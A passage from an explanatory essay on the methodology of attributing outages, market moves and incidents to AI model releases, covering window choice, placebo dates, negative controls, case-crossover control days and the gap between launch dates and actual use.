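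DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, and commentators blamed it for a huge fall in Nvidia's share price on 27 January. A seven-day window that includes the release day ends on 26 January, so it misses the fall. Most people would want to add a day, and they might be right, but the longer window would then have to apply to every other release and event in the study.

*The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) lists both the release of R1 and the day the market reacted, 27 January, but measures share prices from the release. This is sensible because nobody could have picked 27 January without knowing what the market did that day.

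The choice of laboratories can determine a study's result. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, extended Andrews and Farboodi's work to 47 releases, 23 of them open-weight. Yields on 30-year US government bonds fell by 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points around closed releases and rose by 0.11 to 0.15 around open ones. When all 47 releases were pooled, the change was indistinguishable from zero. Andrews and Farboodi report that adding Meta and DeepSeek to their list makes little difference, but Björkegren also added open models from Alibaba, Mistral, Google and OpenAI.

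Both studies used the same public leaderboard to help choose their laboratories, so there is no sign that anyone picked a list to suit a result. The lists still differ. Borri and colleagues count Meta and DeepSeek as frontier providers but not xAI, while Andrews and Farboodi's main list includes xAI but not Meta or DeepSeek, so Grok 4 is a frontier release only in their study. The lists also change over time. According to MIT Sloan, an earlier version of Andrews and Farboodi's study used 15 dates from five laboratories, compared with 30 dates from four now.

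The best protection against chance matches is to write the rules down before opening a release calendar. The rules should specify which systems could plausibly have caused the event, which kind of date to use, how long the window is, and which dated copy of the release list to use. If a striking coincidence suggested the idea, it should be tested only on other events.

### Placebo dates and control days

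Placebo dates show how often a method finds a link where there is none. For a single event, an analyst can draw a few thousand random dates from the same year and calculate the fraction that fall within the window after a release. This fraction estimates the coverage share and already accounts for clustering among releases.

For a group of events, the analyst compares the number of matches with the number expected by chance. Suppose 18 of 20 outages in 2025 came within a week of a release on Keenable's list. At 80% coverage, 16 would match by chance on average. If the outages were independent, 18 or more would match by chance about 21% of the time, and all 20 would match in about one in 87 studies.

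Andrews and Farboodi use placebo dates to test whether bond yields move around releases. They draw 5,000 sets of random trading days, with the same number in each year as in the real list. Releases became more frequent over time, so placebo dates spread evenly over the whole period would fall too often in 2023 and too rarely in 2025. The method assumes that releases fall at random within each year, which may not hold if rivals time their releases in response to each other. Their second test therefore keeps the release dates fixed and shifts the whole series of bond yields forwards or backwards by up to 199 trading days.

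Yields at some maturities fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average around releases. With a window of 15 trading days on either side of a release, the p-value, corrected for the many bonds tested, was 0.039 using placebo dates and 0.080 using shifted yields. With 30 days on either side, the p-values were 0.132 and 0.150. This is moderate evidence for a link, and it is weaker with the wider window or the more cautious shifted-yield test.

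The wider windows also cover every trading day of 2025, leaving no days without a nearby release for comparison. Both bond studies handle this overlap with a regression that treats each day's change as the sum of the effects of all the releases around it. For example, a day might be three days after one release and ten days before another. This requires assuming that every release in a group has the same effect a given number of days before or after it, which Andrews and Farboodi acknowledge is imperfect.

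Another check uses negative controls, which are outcomes that the suspected cause could not have affected. For AI releases, these could be earthquakes, and a method that linked the two more often than expected by chance would be producing too many false positives. *Bias, Precision and Timeliness of Historical (Background) Rate Comparison Methods* used negative controls to test a common way of monitoring vaccines, which compares illness after vaccination with illness in an earlier period. Most of the analyses overestimated the risk, and false-positive rates ranged from 20% to 100%. Adjusting the results with the negative controls reduced false positives to the intended level but left more real effects undetected.

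Epidemiologists often use a case-crossover design to study sudden events. *The case-crossover design via penalized regression* explains that the design compares a subject's exposure just before an event with the same subject's exposure at other times, so it needs no separate control group. Nobody seems to have published a case-crossover study of AI releases, but the design would suit outages well.

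One difficulty with releases is that everyone is exposed to the same calendar. *Optimising the case-crossover design for use in shared exposure settings* warns that when exposure is rising, control dates chosen only from before the event will always have less exposure. If outages in 2025, when coverage was 80%, were compared with control dates a year earlier, when it was 65%, this bias would make releases appear to more than double the odds of an outage even if they had no effect.

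Choosing control days from both before and after the event avoids most of this. *Suicide Around the Anniversary of a Parent’s Death in Sweden* uses the same weekday in the same month. For a death on Monday 8 March 2010, the control days are 1, 15, 22 and 29 March. For an outage on Thursday 24 September 2026, they would be 3, 10 and 17 September. In the September ledger, 3 and 24 September fall within a week of a launch, while 10 and 17 September don't. With a few hundred outages, an analyst could test whether outage days fall near launches more often than their control days do. A month in which every day is near a launch adds no information, so the design works best with a strict list of launches or a short window.

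### A named system and the day people used it

The calculations so far concern a link to any release at all, which is about the weakest link anyone could propose. A link to a named system is far more specific. The seven-day window for a single release covers 1.9% of a year, so a match could have a likelihood ratio of up to 52, provided that the investigator had a reason other than the date for naming that system. A known path from the system to the event is stronger evidence still. If a company's logs show that its software called a new model just before deleting the wrong files, that evidence doesn't depend on how many other releases there were at the time.

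*The Role of AI in Online Reviews* (2026) looks for changes in online reviews around dates on which OpenAI released models, cut prices or did both. Reviews changed mainly around new releases and little around price cuts alone. This difference makes a general trend a less likely explanation, but other companies' models launched at about the same time could still have contributed.

Harm can also occur long after a release, and its recorded date may be later still. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) notes that incident databases typically use the date of the report, which can be days or months after the event. A seven-day window based on these dates partly measures how quickly journalists report incidents.

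Using the later date can reverse the order of events. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compares AI incidents with the risks that companies had disclosed in their filings. It dates 1,036 of its 1,901 matched incidents by when the harm began. If it used the date they were recorded instead, 106 of them would look as if the company had disclosed the risk beforehand, because the filing came after the harm began but before anyone recorded it.

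Gradual effects may have no useful event date. *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* (2025) tested for a break in UK public-sector hiring at three dates, including the month of the 2023 Bletchley summit on AI safety, and found none. The change was spread over late 2023 and early 2024. Many releases fell within those months, and an analyst looking for a cause could have chosen any of them.

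For questions about harm, the date of use is often more relevant than the date of launch, because an accident in the week of a launch may well involve an older model. MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don’t Tell Us* reports that older models often keep their users when newer ones come out, even on OpenRouter, where switching is easy. Claude Sonnet 3.7 drew demand away from Sonnet 3.5 but took little or none from rivals' models.

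Records of AI use exist, but few researchers can see them. Borri and colleagues had OpenRouter data showing how much each anonymous user used each model each day from January 2024 to April 2026. They estimate that OpenRouter handles about 2% of the world's AI use. They found that shares whose prices moved most closely with growth in AI use earned 0.60 percentage points a week more than those whose prices moved least closely with it. When they excluded weeks with frontier releases, the difference was still 0.34 points, so more than half of it remained in weeks that a study of launch dates would not examine.

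Even good records of chatbot use may not identify which version people were using. *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes how a study might measure chatbot use and depression over 12 months with questionnaires and app logs, and lists changes to the chatbot between measurements as one difficulty. The logs would therefore need to include the model snapshot and the version of the software around it.

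Suppose a hospital starts using a model six weeks after its launch, and the hospital's booking system fails two days later. A seven-day window around the hospital's first use would include the failure, but one around the launch would not. With launches as frequent as they were in 2025, the failure would probably also fall within a week of some other model's launch. An investigator who checked only launch dates could easily blame a model the hospital had never used.
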